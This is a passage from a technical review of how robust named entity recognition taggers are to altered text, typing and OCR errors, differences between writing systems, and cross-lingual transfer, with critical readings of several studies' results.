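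Srinivasan and Vajjala report one score per altered set, without error margins or repeated shuffles, so small differences between scores are weak evidence. If 800 MultiCoNER sentences contain about 1,000 names, chance can easily move an F1 near 0.8 by a point or more. Chance is probably why masking combined with shuffled names appears to lower the score on English MultiCoNER slightly less than either change alone.

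Paraphrasing produced the largest drops on English CoNLL and MultiCoNER, up to 20 points for Stanza. But these drops compare scores on small samples that Quillbot paraphrased with original scores on the full test sets. The two authors acknowledge that they are therefore not directly comparable with the other drops. Scoring the same few hundred sentences before paraphrasing would have provided a matching baseline.

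Masking lowered F1 at least as much as either kind of name replacement in nine of the ten rows. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in English, as did Walkowiak in Polish. The choice of names accounts for much of the difference from RockNER, which used deliberately difficult ones. Here, shuffled names come from the same test set, and Faker doesn't replace organisation names. Random masking also breaks the grammar more than replacing a single word with a synonym, as Walkowiak did. The results therefore don't show that these taggers rely more on context than on names.

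In Hindi, Faker names lower the score by only 1 point, while shuffled names lower it by 7. The printed Hindi sentences, which were translated from English, are full of foreign names in Devanagari script, such as Wadowice, Rusbridger and St Bernard's F.C. Faker replaces some of these with ordinary Indian names, which are probably easier for the tagger, as common American names were in Agarwal and colleagues' English tests.

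### Why the German results disagree

The weakness in German does not appear on CoNLL, though it should if the language itself made taggers fragile. Stanza lost 7 points in English and 5 in German, and Flair lost 9 and 7. These are the study's best-controlled comparisons between languages, since each uses the same toolkit on two datasets with the same four entity types, labelled by the same group. The texts still differ, since the English ones are Reuters news and the German ones come from a daily newspaper.

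The dataset clearly matters, because uncased mBERT lost 20 points on MultiCoNER and 8 on the other German dataset. MultiCoNER has more entity types, including products and creative works, its labels are automatic, and many of its German sentences are machine translations. Any of these could make a tagger less stable. MultiCoNER's lack of capitals is an unlikely cause, since an uncased tagger ignores them anyway. But MultiCoNER is not always harder under these alterations, since TNER lost less on it than on CoNLL in English.

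Srinivasan and Vajjala suggest that the lower clean score on German MultiCoNER, 0.70 compared with 0.83 on CoNLL, may explain the larger drop. Their other results don't fit this explanation well, because the clean scores in Hindi (0.62) and on W-NUT (0.60) were even lower but the drops were smaller (14 and 7 points).

The remaining possible explanation is the tagger. On MultiCoNER, every English score comes from TNER and every German and Hindi score from uncased mBERT, so a difference between languages could equally be a difference between taggers. Scores on unaltered text from other work suggest that the tagger accounts for at least part of the gap between English and German. German trails English by 11 points in the robustness study before any alteration, but when Malmasi and colleagues used XLM-R for both languages, it scored 0.816 on MultiCoNER's German Wikipedia sentences and 0.789 on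 the English ones. Fetahu and colleagues also found that XLM-R scored higher in German (0.71) than in English (0.61) on the dataset's second version, although that English test set contains artificial typing errors.

The tagger cannot be the whole explanation either, because Faker names lowered uncased mBERT's score by 15 points in German but 1 in Hindi on the same dataset. Fine-tuning mBERT on English MultiCoNER as well would have taken little extra work and shown how much of the gap between English and the other two languages came from TNER.

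The size of the German drop is also uncertain. The main results give 0.70 and 0.50, but a more detailed evaluation in the appendix gives 0.73 and 0.61 for what appears to be the same test, a drop of 12 points instead of 20. A second training run or a second set of altered sentences is a more likely cause than the different scoring programs used in the two evaluations, since those programs agree exactly on English CoNLL and on Hindi. With the appendix figures, the German drop is still three times the English drop on MultiCoNER, but smaller than the Hindi drop.

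The study uses only one Hindi dataset, so it cannot separate the effects of the language from those of the dataset. The low clean score for Hindi may not be due to the language, since the same model can score very differently on two Hindi datasets. In *HiNER* (2022), which introduces a large Hindi dataset, mBERT scored 0.911 on a version of that dataset with three entity types and 0.621 on an older Hindi dataset, FIRE 2014.

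### What the uncased model removes

Uncased processing removes diacritics as well as capitals. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, explain that a program usually splits each accented character into a base letter and a separate mark, then deletes every character that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes as a nonspacing mark. They note that BERT's original uncased models were trained on text stripped in this way. In German this deletes the umlaut, so *schön* ("beautiful") becomes *schon* ("already").

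In Hindi, uncased multilingual BERT deletes several vowel signs, which are a normal part of the spelling. A user's report on the Hugging Face forum, *BERT WordPiece Tokenizer*, shows its output for a short Hindi sentence. *Apne* ("own") has lost its final vowel, and *mein* ("in") is reduced to the letter for *m*. The cased version keeps both words intact. Google had recommended the cased version since November 2018, especially for languages with non-Latin alphabets. Srinivasan and Vajjala did not test the cased version, so it is unknown how many points higher it would have scored in Hindi.

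They probably also used an uncased model to fill the masked gaps. In their altered German sentences, new nouns such as *skulptur* lack the capital that German requires. In one Hindi sentence, the words for "first character" appear as परथम पातर instead of प्रथम पात्र, without the marks that join consonants. These errors don't affect the uncased tagger, because its tokeniser strips correctly spelled words in the same way, so they can't explain the drop in Hindi.

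The missing marks would matter to anyone who reused the Hindi sentences to test a tagger that uses full spellings, such as XLM-R. Stanza and Flair are case-sensitive, but Flair lost only 2 points on the masked German set, compared with 5 for uncased mBERT. The lower-case nouns may even have helped, because German normally capitalises all nouns and names stand out more when some other nouns are in lower case.

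### Wrong types and lost names

Srinivasan and Vajjala compared strict F1 with span-only F1 for one dataset in each language, before and after masking plus shuffled names.

| Dataset | Tagger | Strict F1 | Span-only F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL | TNER | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.95 → 0.92 |
| German MultiCoNER | mBERT | 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.81 → 0.73 |
| Hindi MultiCoNER | mBERT | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.61 |

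In English, strict F1 fell 9 points and span-only F1 only 3. TNER still found most of the names and marked their boundaries correctly, but it gave more of them the wrong type. German strict F1 fell 12 points and span-only F1 fell 8. In Hindi the drops were 14 and 12 points, so most of the loss came from names that the tagger missed or marked with the wrong boundaries. Neither German nor Hindi showed the English pattern, in which type errors increased more than boundary errors. It is again impossible to tell whether language caused the difference, because the English analysis used CoNLL and the German and Hindi analyses used MultiCoNER.

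In English, scores fell most for organisations. Their strict F1 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, but their span-only F1 only from 0.94 to 0.91. The two authors attribute this to the variety within the type, since not every organisation fits every sentence about an organisation. They were surprised that the miscellaneous type, which is at least as varied, fell only from 0.83 to 0.79. It includes many nationality adjectives such as "Italian", which are probably easy to recognise in almost any sentence.

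In German, scores for creative works fell by 15 points under strict scoring and 14 under span-only scoring. A film or book title in lower case can look like ordinary text, so a tagger that loses its clues may well miss the whole title. Scores for Hindi locations fell by 20 points under strict scoring but only 10 under span-only scoring, so the tagger still found the boundaries of many locations but gave them the wrong type. Scores for Hindi person names fell by 15 points under strict scoring and 20 under span-only scoring.

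### Reading the errors

The printed examples include failures on sentences that a reader would find easy. Stanza recognised "Nicol" as a person in a sentence about a sportsman who "was full of praise for his opponent", but missed the surname "Major" in the same place. In *Der kleine Elmir verläßt den Raum* ("Little Elmir leaves the room"), a German tagger found "Elmir" but missed "Treutel" and "Melek" in its place. Stanza also no longer recognised the mining company Bre-X when a paraphrase moved it to the start of the sentence and made it the subject of "estimates".

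Other examples reflect less badly on the taggers. In an English cricket score, the original labels make Tasmania a location and its opponent, Victoria, an organisation. Replacing the final full stop with a colon made Stanza label Victoria a location too. The punctuation should not matter, but the two teams now at least have the same label. Stanza also changed Indianapolis from a location to an organisation when "closes with games" became "begins with games", although Indianapolis is a team with games to play in both sentences. Srinivasan and Vajjala accept that the original labels are ambiguous in these two cases, but object that such small edits changed the answer at all. That is a fair criticism of a tagger's consistency, but the changes are weaker evidence about accuracy, because F1 counts a change away from a doubtful label as an error.

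Masking removes the evidence for the original label in some sentences. In one Hindi sentence, a player's next club in 1937 was St Bernard's F.C. Masking turned "next club" into "first character", and the tagger then labelled the club a person. "F.C." still identifies a football club, but the rest of the sentence now suggests a person. In another, a director's return to directing with the film *Frankenstein Unbound* became a return to his village, and the tagger labelled the first half of the title a corporation and the second half a group. After masking, a German sentence about the Korean War pairs "China" with a plural verb, so the tagger made its error on an ungrammatical sentence.

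### Higher scores on social media

On W-NUT, TNER's score rose from 0.60 on the original test set to 0.63 with shuffled names, 0.64 with Faker names and 0.65 after paraphrasing. It fell to 0.58 with masking and to 0.53 with masking plus shuffled names. Srinivasan and Vajjala attribute both drops to the difference between social-media posts and the cleaner text on which the masking model had trained. They describe the W-NUT tagger as relatively robust to the other three alterations, and suggest that standard F1 should not be the only criterion for choosing a model.

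The alterations probably made the text easier. Faker replaces W-NUT's unusual names of people and places with conventional ones, and Quillbot turns untidy posts into grammatical English. Neither explanation applies to shuffling, which keeps the same names, so chance may account for some of that 3-point rise. A higher score on easier text is not evidence of robustness. The same alteration can make clean newspaper text harder and noisy text easier.

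### Limits of the study and later tests

Srinivasan and Vajjala acknowledge that masking can add noise and that they had no automatic way to guarantee grammatical sentences. They expect the effect on their main findings to be small, because the masked words are few, many faulty sentences did not change the predictions, and the original datasets already contain scorecards, slang and automatic labels. They suggest that people could help select suitable sentences in future.

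They did not measure how many altered sentences were ungrammatical or had doubtful labels. Ratings by human judges, like those Dirkson and colleagues collected, would have been especially useful in all three languages, because if masking breaks Hindi grammar more often than English grammar, the same rule makes the test harder for the Hindi tagger. The printed examples suggest this could be happening. One Hindi sentence has the wrong form of the word for "of" in the phrase "on the basis of".

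The results are also limited to encoders and recurrent taggers available by early 2023, with no generative models. Further training on some of the altered sentences raised scores on the rest.

No direct replication seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The closest extension is *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (2024), which cites the study and applies altered names and contexts to languages with less labelled data. It mainly compares taggers trained in those languages with taggers transferred from a better-resourced one. Walkowiak's Polish experiments used a different method and different taggers. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested spelling mistakes.

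A repeat of the 2023 German and Hindi tests could now use better data. *Universal NER v2* (2026) adds 11 datasets in 10 languages to a collection with shared annotation guidelines, and several of them are parallel test sets, with the same content in different languages. It does not test altered text, but altering those parallel sentences and running one encoder on all of them would remove the differences in content, labelling and tagger that make the 2023 results so hard to interpret.

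## Character errors and writing systems

Most of the altered sentences so far used different but correctly spelled words. Natural noise, such as typing and scanning errors, mostly changes single characters. Taggers usually still work when the error is in the words around a name, but often fail when it is in the name itself. The harm also depends on the writing system, because scripts differ in how they mark names and in how much of a name one character makes up.

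### From a typing error to a wrong label

A subword tokeniser's vocabulary rarely contains misspelt words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of a language model's tokeniser that keeps "young" as a single piece but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The model therefore starts from the learned vectors of a pronoun and a fragment, and its layers have to recover the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

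Taggers are also vulnerable because they usually take a word's label from its first piece. Suppose a lower-cased text misspells the singer Neil Young's name with one extra letter, as "neil youneg", and the tagger uses this tokeniser. The surname's label then depends on the final vector for "you", a word that is rarely part of a name. That vector also contains information from "neil", so the label may still be correct. If it isn't, and the tagger marks only "neil" as a person, strict scoring counts the boundary error twice.

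A typing error changes both a word's letters and the number of pieces the word is split into. To separate the two effects, the same study also splits correctly spelt words into as many pieces as their misspelt versions.

*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of language models with different tokenisers, found that tokenisers with whole-word pieces tended to be more vulnerable to noise, because a small typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar parts, as in its example of "doctor" typed as "doctro". Tokenisers with smaller pieces split the two spellings more consistently, and byte-level models always split text into bytes, so a typo doesn't affect how the rest of the word is split. By the same reasoning, an error may do more damage to a name that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, such as "London", than to a rare surname that it already splits into several pieces, although the tagger had probably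 learned less about the surname to begin with.

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a test by Benamar and colleagues of two French versions of BERT. They drew 100 misspelt words from each of three text collections and compared the tokens of each word with those of its correct spelling. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 in legal texts, 0.27 in emails and 0.39 in medical texts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With part-of-speech information added, one of the models reached 0.92 on the emails, so information about a word's grammatical role can offset much of the effect of a misspelling.

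*SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a tokeniser for Indian languages, measures the change in the pieces themselves. If A is the set of pieces before a small change and B the set after it, then:

overlap = number of pieces in both A and B / number of pieces in A or B

One study changed the spelling or ending of 10,000 words each in Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi, then split the words with byte-pair encoding, a common method that builds its vocabulary by merging frequent neighbouring pieces. The average overlap between the pieces of the original and changed words was 0.386 in Hindi, 0.319 in Gujarati and 0.305 in Marathi. An overlap of 0 means that the two words share no pieces, as with "young" and "youneg". Hindi and Marathi both use the Devanagari script, so script alone does not determine how stable the pieces are. The study didn't test taggers on these words, and a change in pieces does not necessarily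 lead to a wrong label.

### Names in different scripts

In English, a capital letter distinguishes "Turkey" from "turkey". German capitalises every noun, so *Essen* can be a city or a meal. Hindi, Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters, so a tagger must find names from the words themselves and their context.

Arabic attaches prepositions and the word "and" to the start of names. *Bārīs* (باريس) is Paris, and *bi-Bārīs* (بباريس) is "in Paris". The added letter is the same as the first letter of the name, so a program that imitates typing errors by doubling a letter may add a preposition instead of a mistake. Writers also usually omit short vowels, so words are short and many have similar spellings. Removing the first letter of *Muḥammad* (محمد) leaves حمد, which can be read as *Ḥamad*, another man's name, or *ḥamd*, "praise".

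Younes lists these features among the possible reasons why AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.842 when English BERT had passed 0.924 with less training text (16 gigabytes compared with 23). Subword tokenisers often cut Arabic words at points that don't match their grammatical parts. However, the two scores come from different datasets, and Younes also points to data quality and inconsistent labels, so the gap doesn't measure how difficult Arabic is.

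Finnish and Turkish, like Polish, put endings on names. "In Helsinki" is *Helsingissä* in Finnish, where the ending also changes a letter of the stem. "In Ankara" is *Ankara'da* in Turkish, where an apostrophe separates the name from the ending. People often leave out the apostrophe in casual writing, and without that one character nothing marks where the name stops.

A typical error in Chinese text replaces one whole character with another. A person who types by sound may pick a character with the same pronunciation, and scanning software may output one with a similar shape. Fetahu and colleagues give 千 and 午 as look-alikes of 干, and 方 and 房 as sound-alikes of 防. The wrong character is usually a common one with its own meaning, so the tokeniser produces no odd fragments that might reveal the mistake. The error can even turn one real name into another. The provinces 山西 (Shanxi) and 陕西 (Shaanxi)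 differ in one character, and the two characters differ in sound only by tone. If one name replaces the other, a tagger that labels it a location is still scored as correct, although the text now refers to the wrong province.

Since characters carry different amounts of a name, "one error per name" is not the same test in every script. Delhi is a convenient example:

| Language | Written form | Units | Share changed by one edit | Chance of any error at 5% per unit |
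|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Delhi | 5 letters | 20% | 23% |
| Hindi | दिल्ली | 6 code points | 17% | 26% |
| Chinese | 德里 | 2 characters | 50% | 10% |

A code point is the number that Unicode gives to a letter or mark. The Hindi spelling of Delhi has six code points, which represent three consonants, two vowel signs and a mark that joins two of the consonants. A reader sees only two written syllables, दि and ल्ली. Counted in syllables, one edit affects half the name, as in Chinese.

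The last column assumes that errors strike each unit independently with probability p, so that a name of n units contains at least one error with this probability:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single edit per name damages the Chinese name most. With a fixed error rate per character, the Chinese name stays intact more often than the other two, but any error does more damage to it. A study's choice of noise rate can therefore make Chinese look more or less fragile.

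### Lost capitals

Capital letters are the clearest example of a clue that only some languages have. In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) trained a recurrent tagger with a CRF layer on English CoNLL-2003 and then lowercased the test set. Entity F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.34. A part-of-speech tagger of the same design, trained and tested on a different collection, had a smaller drop in accuracy, from 97.85% to 88.66%, probably because most words were already lowercase.

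They compared several remedies, including truecasing, in which a program restores the missing capitals:

| Training text | Treatment of test text | F1, original test set | F1, lower-cased test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Lower-cased | Lower-cased | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both versions together | None | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Original | Truecased | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Truecased | Truecased | 0.90 | 0.90 |

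A tagger that had never seen capitals scored 0.89, so English names are fairly easy to find without them. The 58-point drop occurs when a tagger learns to depend on capitals and is then tested on text without them. Training on text with and without capitals prevented nearly all of this drop and lowered the score on the original test set by less than a point. It also raised the F1 for finding names of any type in real tweets from 0.59 to 0.66.

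Truecasing only the test text worked poorly. The truecaser had learned its casing conventions from Wikipedia, whereas CoNLL-2003 contains headlines and league tables in capitals. It also sometimes left names in lower case, as in "Mr. susulu". A second paper, *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining* (Mayhew, Gupta and Roth, 2019), left the text unchanged and gave the tagger the truecaser's predictions as an additional input. This raised scores on lower-cased text and produced the best result at the time on W-NUT 2017.

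Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, ran the lower-case test in three languages with taggers of one design:

| Language | Original text | Lower-cased text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.49 | 43 |
| Czech | 0.83 | 0.51 | 32 |
| German | 0.83 | 0.74 | 9 |

They attribute the small German drop to the spelling rule. In English and Czech most capitalised words are names, so capitals were a useful cue for the taggers, but in German a capital shows only that a word is probably a noun. The English and German texts both come from CoNLL-2003, and the result is what one would expect from the spelling rules, so it is better evidence of a real difference between languages than most comparisons in this field, though it doesn't show that German taggers are more robust in general.

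### Typing errors in MultiCoNER v2

The text of MultiCoNER v2 is already in lower case, so its noise test measures only damage to spelling. Fetahu and colleagues trained XLM-R on clean sentences and added errors to 30% of the test sentences in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Swedish and Chinese. Six of these seven languages use the Latin alphabet. Hindi, Bangla, Farsi and German have no noisy subsets, so the test doesn't cover scripts with attached vowel signs or the Arabic script.

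For each noisy sentence, the program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, cut off at 3, and adds one. This gives one error in 37.5% of noisy sentences, two in another 37.5%, three in 19% and four in 6%. In the six languages with the Latin alphabet, it then chooses among the following changes, shown here on "baghdad":

| Change | Probability | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
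| Add a neighbouring letter on the keyboard | 0.1 | baghjdad |
| Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | 0.2 | bsghdad |
| Replace a letter with one that looks similar | 0.2 | baqhdad |
| Skip a letter | 0.2 | baghad |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 0.1 | bagdhad |
| Repeat a letter | 0.2 | baghhdad |

In Chinese, the program replaces whole characters instead. It takes the substitutes from a published dictionary, whose makers used text-recognition software to find look-alikes and speech-recognition software to find sound-alikes.

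In a separate experiment, which also covered Ukrainian, Fetahu and colleagues made two versions of every test sentence, one with errors only in the context and one with errors only in the names. The table gives macro F1. The first two columns of scores are plain averages of their published results for the 33 entity types, except the Ukrainian clean score, which is their own overall figure.

| Language | Clean subset | Noisy subset | Errors in context only | Errors in names only |
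|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Portuguese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Swedish | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Ukrainian | 0.57 | – | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Errors in names lowered scores more than errors in the context did in all eight languages, by about 9 points on average. The gap was widest in Ukrainian, where scores fell by about 3 points when the errors were in the context and 16 when they were in the names. Both conditions draw the number of errors in the same way, so this is a fairer comparison of names and context than RockNER's. However, an error still takes up a larger part of a short name than of the surrounding sentence, and that alone would produce some gap.

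Noise lowered F1 more for some types of name than for others. In English, F1 for athletes fell from 0.74 on clean sentences to 0.70 on noisy ones, while F1 for organisations fell from 0.57 to 0.42. A sentence about an athlete often mentions a sport or a team, which may be enough to identify the type when the name is misspelt.

### Does noise do more damage in Chinese?

Fetahu and colleagues also varied the share of noisy sentences. With half the test data corrupted, macro F1 fell by about 9% in Chinese and by 4% to 5.5% in the other languages. This agrees with the gap between the clean and noisy subsets, which is 17 points in Chinese and 8 to 10 in the other six languages. It adds little new evidence, however, because corrupting half the sentences should lower the score roughly half as much as corrupting all of them.

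The results differ in the experiment with errors only in names, where Chinese loses 13 points relative to the clean subset, the same as English, and Swedish and Ukrainian lose 16. Chinese also scores lower on the noisy subset (0.43) than when every error falls on a name (0.48). This is odd, because 15% of the errors in the noisy subset fall on the context, where they should do less harm. The other six languages with a noisy subset score higher on it than with errors only in names, as expected.

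Part of the Chinese data is also unreliable. Fetahu and colleagues give F1 scores of zero on clean Chinese sentences for aerospace manufacturers and artworks, but 0.56 and 0.46 for the same types on the whole test set. Without these two types, the Chinese averages are 0.65 on clean sentences and 0.46 on noisy ones. The drop on noisy sentences is still large, and the published procedure doesn't explain why the other experiment doesn't reproduce it.

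Even if the larger drop is real, it may not be due to the language. Replacing a Chinese character can remove half a name, whereas swapping two letters in other languages leaves most of a name readable. The program also introduces the same number of errors per sentence in every language, although the unit it corrupts is a whole character in Chinese and a single letter elsewhere.

Machine translation could also contribute. Human annotators judged over 90% of the translations accurate, and errors in the context lowered the Chinese score by only about 6 points, so poorly translated context is probably not the main cause. Translation may still affect the names. Many foreign names in Chinese are strings of characters chosen for their sound, and a wrong character can destroy the pattern that marks the string as foreign. The Chinese training set is also smaller, with 9,759 sentences compared with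 more than 16,000 for each of the other languages with a noisy subset. German has a similar amount of training data (9,785 sentences) and was also translated from English, so a noisy German subset would have helped to separate the effects of translation and training-set size from those of the script.

### Competition systems under noise

*SemEval-2023 Task 2* reports results on the same noisy sentences for 47 teams, whose systems date from January 2023 or earlier. Averaged over teams and languages, macro F1 was about 10 points lower on noisy text. It fell by 11.1 points when the errors were in names and by 4.3 when they were in the context. Most of the top systems looked up information about names in Wikipedia or Wikidata and gave it to an encoder along with the sentence.

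| Team | English, clean → noisy | Chinese, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| NetEase.AI | – | 0.88 → 0.69 |
| SRCB | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.87 → 0.39 |
| PAI | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.86 → 0.42 |
| DAMO-NLP | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.54 |
| USTC-NELSLIP | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.55 |
| CAIR-NLP | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.45 |

Seventeen teams entered both the English and the Chinese track, and 16 of them lost more points in Chinese. The exception had a clean Chinese score of only 0.08, so its score could not fall much. The noisy Chinese subset is therefore hard for many kinds of system as well as for plain XLM-R. But all the teams used the same sentences, so the difficulty could come from either the language or the way the program made the errors.

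Looking names up in a database makes a system more fragile. PAI searched its database for exact strings, which helped on clean text but not on noisy text, because a misspelt name matches nothing. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 in Swedish and from 0.79 to 0.55 in Spanish, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 in French. Nothing about French spelling would make it so much safer than Spanish, so most of the difference must come from the team's system or data for each language. Because one team's losses vary this much within the Latin alphabet, results from a single system are weak evidence of how scripts affect robustness.

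NetEase.AI won the Chinese track by using a BERT model to replace characters that looked wrong before the tagger searched for names. The team was barely ahead of SRCB on clean sentences, but when names contained errors it scored 0.68 and SRCB scored 0.35. Correction suits this noise well because every error is a single wrong character, so the length of the sentence never changes. Real Chinese text also has missing and extra characters, which this approach might handle less well.

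Scores on clean text did not reliably predict scores on noisy text in other languages either. In Swedish, BizNER scored 0.77 on clean sentences and 0.74 on noisy ones. PAI scored 4 points higher than BizNER on clean text but 19 points lower on noisy text.

### Errors that people make

A program that picks edits by fixed probabilities may produce errors that few people would make. Náplava and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from real English, Czech, German and Russian texts in which annotators had corrected the mistakes. Their program, KaziText, copies how often each group of writers drops accents, gets capitals wrong, misspells words, uses a wrong prefix or suffix, or makes errors in punctuation, spacing, word order and common phrases.

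The collections differ widely in how many words contain an error. Native-speaking students made errors in 4.7% of words in English and 5.8% in Czech. The rate was 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech, about twice as high as in two of the English learner collections. A test with equal noise in both languages would compare the taggers fairly, but it would understate how common errors are in text by learners of Czech.

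Náplava and colleagues tested NER in English, German and Czech. They allowed only the first four kinds of error inside names, because the other four can add or remove words and so misalign the labels. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and reported the spread, which few studies in this field do.

F1 fell roughly linearly as the share of altered words rose to 30%. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of errors, but their own NER results qualify this. Spelling and affix errors generally caused the largest drops, but in the web discussions, where writers often ignore capitals, capitalisation errors were especially damaging. The lower-case test shows the same effect in a more extreme form, as the English tagger lost 43 points when only the case of letters changed.

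Missing accents are another error that depends on the language. Czech speakers often leave them out deliberately in informal messages. This problem rarely arises for English taggers, and a noise program designed for English would probably not include it.

Náplava and colleagues also compared two remedies. One was to train the tagger on a mixture of clean and noisy text, and the other was to run a grammar corrector on the input first. Both lowered scores slightly on clean text but raised them on noisier text, with the break-even point at 5% of words containing errors or below. The corrector worked better for NER. They had expected this because a labelled NER dataset is small and a tagger has to learn both the task and the errors from it, whereas a corrector can learn from other text. For machine translation, where they had far more training data, training on noisy text worked better.

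### Scanned newspapers

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of printed pages into text. It confuses letters with similar shapes, and old typefaces, stained paper and faded ink make this worse. The survey *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) describes a second source of error, the step in which software finds the columns and headings and puts them in order. If the software joins a line to the wrong column, the letters and names may all be correct, but the context comes from another article.

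*Old Content and Modern Tools* (2016) shows the effect on nineteenth-century Finnish newspapers. An automatic tool found 10,853 places in 500,000 words of old OCR text, 11,847 after a newer OCR process, and 13,080 in a corrected version. The old text yielded 17% fewer places than the corrected one. These counts include anything the tool marked, right or wrong, so they do not measure accuracy. The two newer versions also had better word order, so letter errors were not the only difference.

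A stricter method adds OCR errors of known types and amounts to text that people have already labelled. *Assessing and Minimizing the Impact of OCR Quality on Named Entity Recognition* did this with several NER benchmarks, and *In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors on named entity recognition* (Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and Sidere, 2022) extended the analysis to entity linking. Because the sentences and labels stay the same, any drop in score comes from the added errors. However, artificial errors can differ from those produced by a particular scanner and newspaper.

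The HIPE-2020 competition, which used old newspapers in English, French and German, measured the noise in each name separately:

noise = edits needed to turn the OCR form into the true form / length of the name

If a scanner reads "Baghdad" as "Baghclad", two edits restore the seven-letter name, so the noise level is 2/7, or 0.29. The organisers could then score systems separately on clean, slightly damaged and badly damaged names. These scores are more useful than an average error rate for the whole page, because a page with few errors may have them in its names. The noise level would be harder to use across scripts, since one wrong character gives 0.2 for "Delhi" and 0.5 for 德里.

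Even good OCR damages many long names. If 2% of characters are wrong and the errors are independent, about 22% of twelve-letter names contain at least one. Real errors cluster on poor pages, so the true share is probably lower. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) uses entities to judge OCR systems.

Training on artificial OCR errors doesn't guarantee good results on names damaged by OCR. In *Data Centric Domain Adaptation for Historical Text with OCR Errors* (2021), a group of neural taggers trained with such errors scored 0.835 on damaged names in French but 0.462 in Dutch. Neither score covers undamaged names, so the difference may come from worse scans or harder names in the Dutch collection.

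### Characters that look the same

Some character errors are invisible to readers. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts but have different code points, so a tokeniser treats "Paris" with a Cyrillic "а" as a different string. An attacker can use this to hide a name from a tagger. Standard Unicode normalisation merges alternative encodings of the same character, but it doesn't merge these two because Unicode treats them as separate letters.

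The problem also arises by accident. Farsi and Arabic keyboards produce different code points for the letter *ye*, although the two look the same in the middle of a word, so Farsi text typed on an Arabic keyboard can contain names that match no entry in a Farsi gazetteer. The look-alike edit in MultiCoNER v2 covers a related error, but the published scores combine it with the other five edits, and the dataset has no noisy Farsi subset. Swapping identical-looking characters would make an unusually clean test, because the swap could not change the correct label.

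## Models trained in one language and tested in another

Most languages have too little labelled text to train a good tagger. Cross-lingual transfer avoids this problem by training the tagger in a language that has enough, such as Spanish, and using it in one that doesn't, such as Asturian. On clean text, transferred taggers usually score lower than taggers trained in the target language, but they tend to lose fewer points when researchers alter the text. The main study of this subject, from 2024, concludes that transferred taggers are somewhat more robust, though most of the difference probably comes from how the sentences in that study were altered.

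### How a tagger crosses languages

A developer fine-tunes a multilingual encoder such as mBERT or XLM-R on labelled sentences in one language, the source, and runs it unchanged on another, the target. The transfer is zero-shot if the training data included no labelled sentences in the target language. In that case, the tagger's output layer was trained only on the vectors of source-language words, so a tagger trained on Spanish can label an Asturian name correctly only if the encoder gives that name a vector like those of Spanish names.

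Names spelled the same in both languages are the easiest case. "Madrid" is identical in Spanish and Asturian, so the training data may already have contained it with the right label. Names with different spellings can still share pieces, as the Spanish *Universidad de Barcelona* and the Catalan *Universitat de Barcelona* do. Encoders also learn from unlabelled text to give similar vectors to words with similar uses in different languages. In the 2024 study, an mBERT tagger trained on Arabic scored 0.672 in Hindi, which has a different script, so transfer can work fairly well with almost no shared spelling.

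Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2022) note in *SLICER* that large multilingual models frequently fail to transfer to languages with few resources, even in NER.

If a transferred tagger succeeds mainly because it remembers names from the source language, replacing those names should cost it much of its score.

### Thirteen pairs of languages

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) tested this on WikiANN with mBERT and XLM-R. They paired 13 target languages with better-resourced languages that are related to them, are spoken nearby or have lent them many words:

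- Arabic with Farsi and Hindi
- Czech with Slovak
- Dutch with Afrikaans
- English with Scots and Welsh
- French with Breton and Occitan
- Indonesian with Malay
- Italian with Sicilian
- Spanish with Aragonese, Asturian and Catalan

For each target language they trained one tagger on the target language itself and another on its partner, then tested both in the target language. They averaged the scores over three runs and altered the test text in five ways:

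1. Replace the first name of every person with a random one from Wiktionary's list for the target language.
2. Replace every place name with a random place from Wiktionary.
3. Replace names that also occur in the training file with names of the same type that occur only in the test file.
4. Keep the names, but replace context words that also occur in the training file with similar words that don't.
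5. Make changes 3 and 4 together.

For example, the Eiffel Tower is *Tour Eiffel* in both French and Breton. The third change could replace it with *Bolz-enor Pariz* (the Arc de Triomphe), a Breton name that isn't in the French training data. The fourth would keep *Tour Eiffel* but replace the ordinary word *tour* later in the sentence.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy also measured how much of each test set the source language could have supplied:

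overlap = name words in the target test set that also occur, with the same label, in the source training set / all name words in the target test set

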